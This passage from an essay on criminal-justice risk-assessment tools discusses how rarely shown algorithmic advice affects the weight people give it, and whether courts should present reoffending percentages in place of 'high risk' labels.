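Workers also paid more attention to advice when it was rare. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it), its average influence was 0.81 under the selective system and 0.32 when it always appeared. This gap may partly reflect the system's selection of cases where advice was more useful. But among workers shown advice at random, those who happened to see it less often also followed it more. In Raji and Liu's simplest model, by contrast, a judge follows a score only once it appears often enough. The workers' behavior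 suggests that a judge who sees the same score, or the same warning, in every file may gradually pay less attention to it.

These workers were laypeople, and courts would find the system hard to adopt. A judge would have to enter a percentage for every defendant, and the system would have to learn from many earlier estimates by judges in cases where the outcome is known. Those cases exclude defendants who stayed in jail. The system could also withhold a low score that the defense wanted to use, and a judge who knew how it worked might take the missing score as a sign that the judge's own estimate was sound.

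A simpler option, proposed in the theoretical paper on recommendations, is to withhold advice when the algorithm is least certain what the right decision is. This would not require an estimate from the judge. Pennsylvania's sentencing form does something similar for medium-risk offenders, but few of the judges Pruss interviewed regularly looked at that entry, so the form provides little evidence about whether the idea could work.

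### A percentage in place of a label

A court could also replace "high risk" with the share of similar people who went on to reoffend. McPhee and colleagues found that juvenile court staff disagreed widely about what a label means, and a stated figure should reduce that disagreement. It would correct both judges who overestimate the risk and those who underestimate it, whereas a general warning encourages the second group to trust the score even less. In New York's probation data, police rearrested 54 percent of the high-risk group. That figure would make a judge who thought "high" meant 90 percent less worried and one who thought it meant 20 percent more worried.

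The wording would need care. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people made fewer errors after reading that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time than after reading that it was right 80 percent of the time, though the difference could be due to chance. A form could avoid relying on one framing by giving both figures, such as 54 people in 100 arrested again and 46 not.

A percentage also requires local records of what happened to people with each score, which Wisconsin did not have for COMPAS when the court wrote the advisement. Boone County's grid already includes such figures, but including them does not test how they affect judges. A percentage can also act as an anchor. It might give judges a more accurate idea of the risk while drawing more of their attention to it, as the scores did in Green and Chen's experiment on release decisions.
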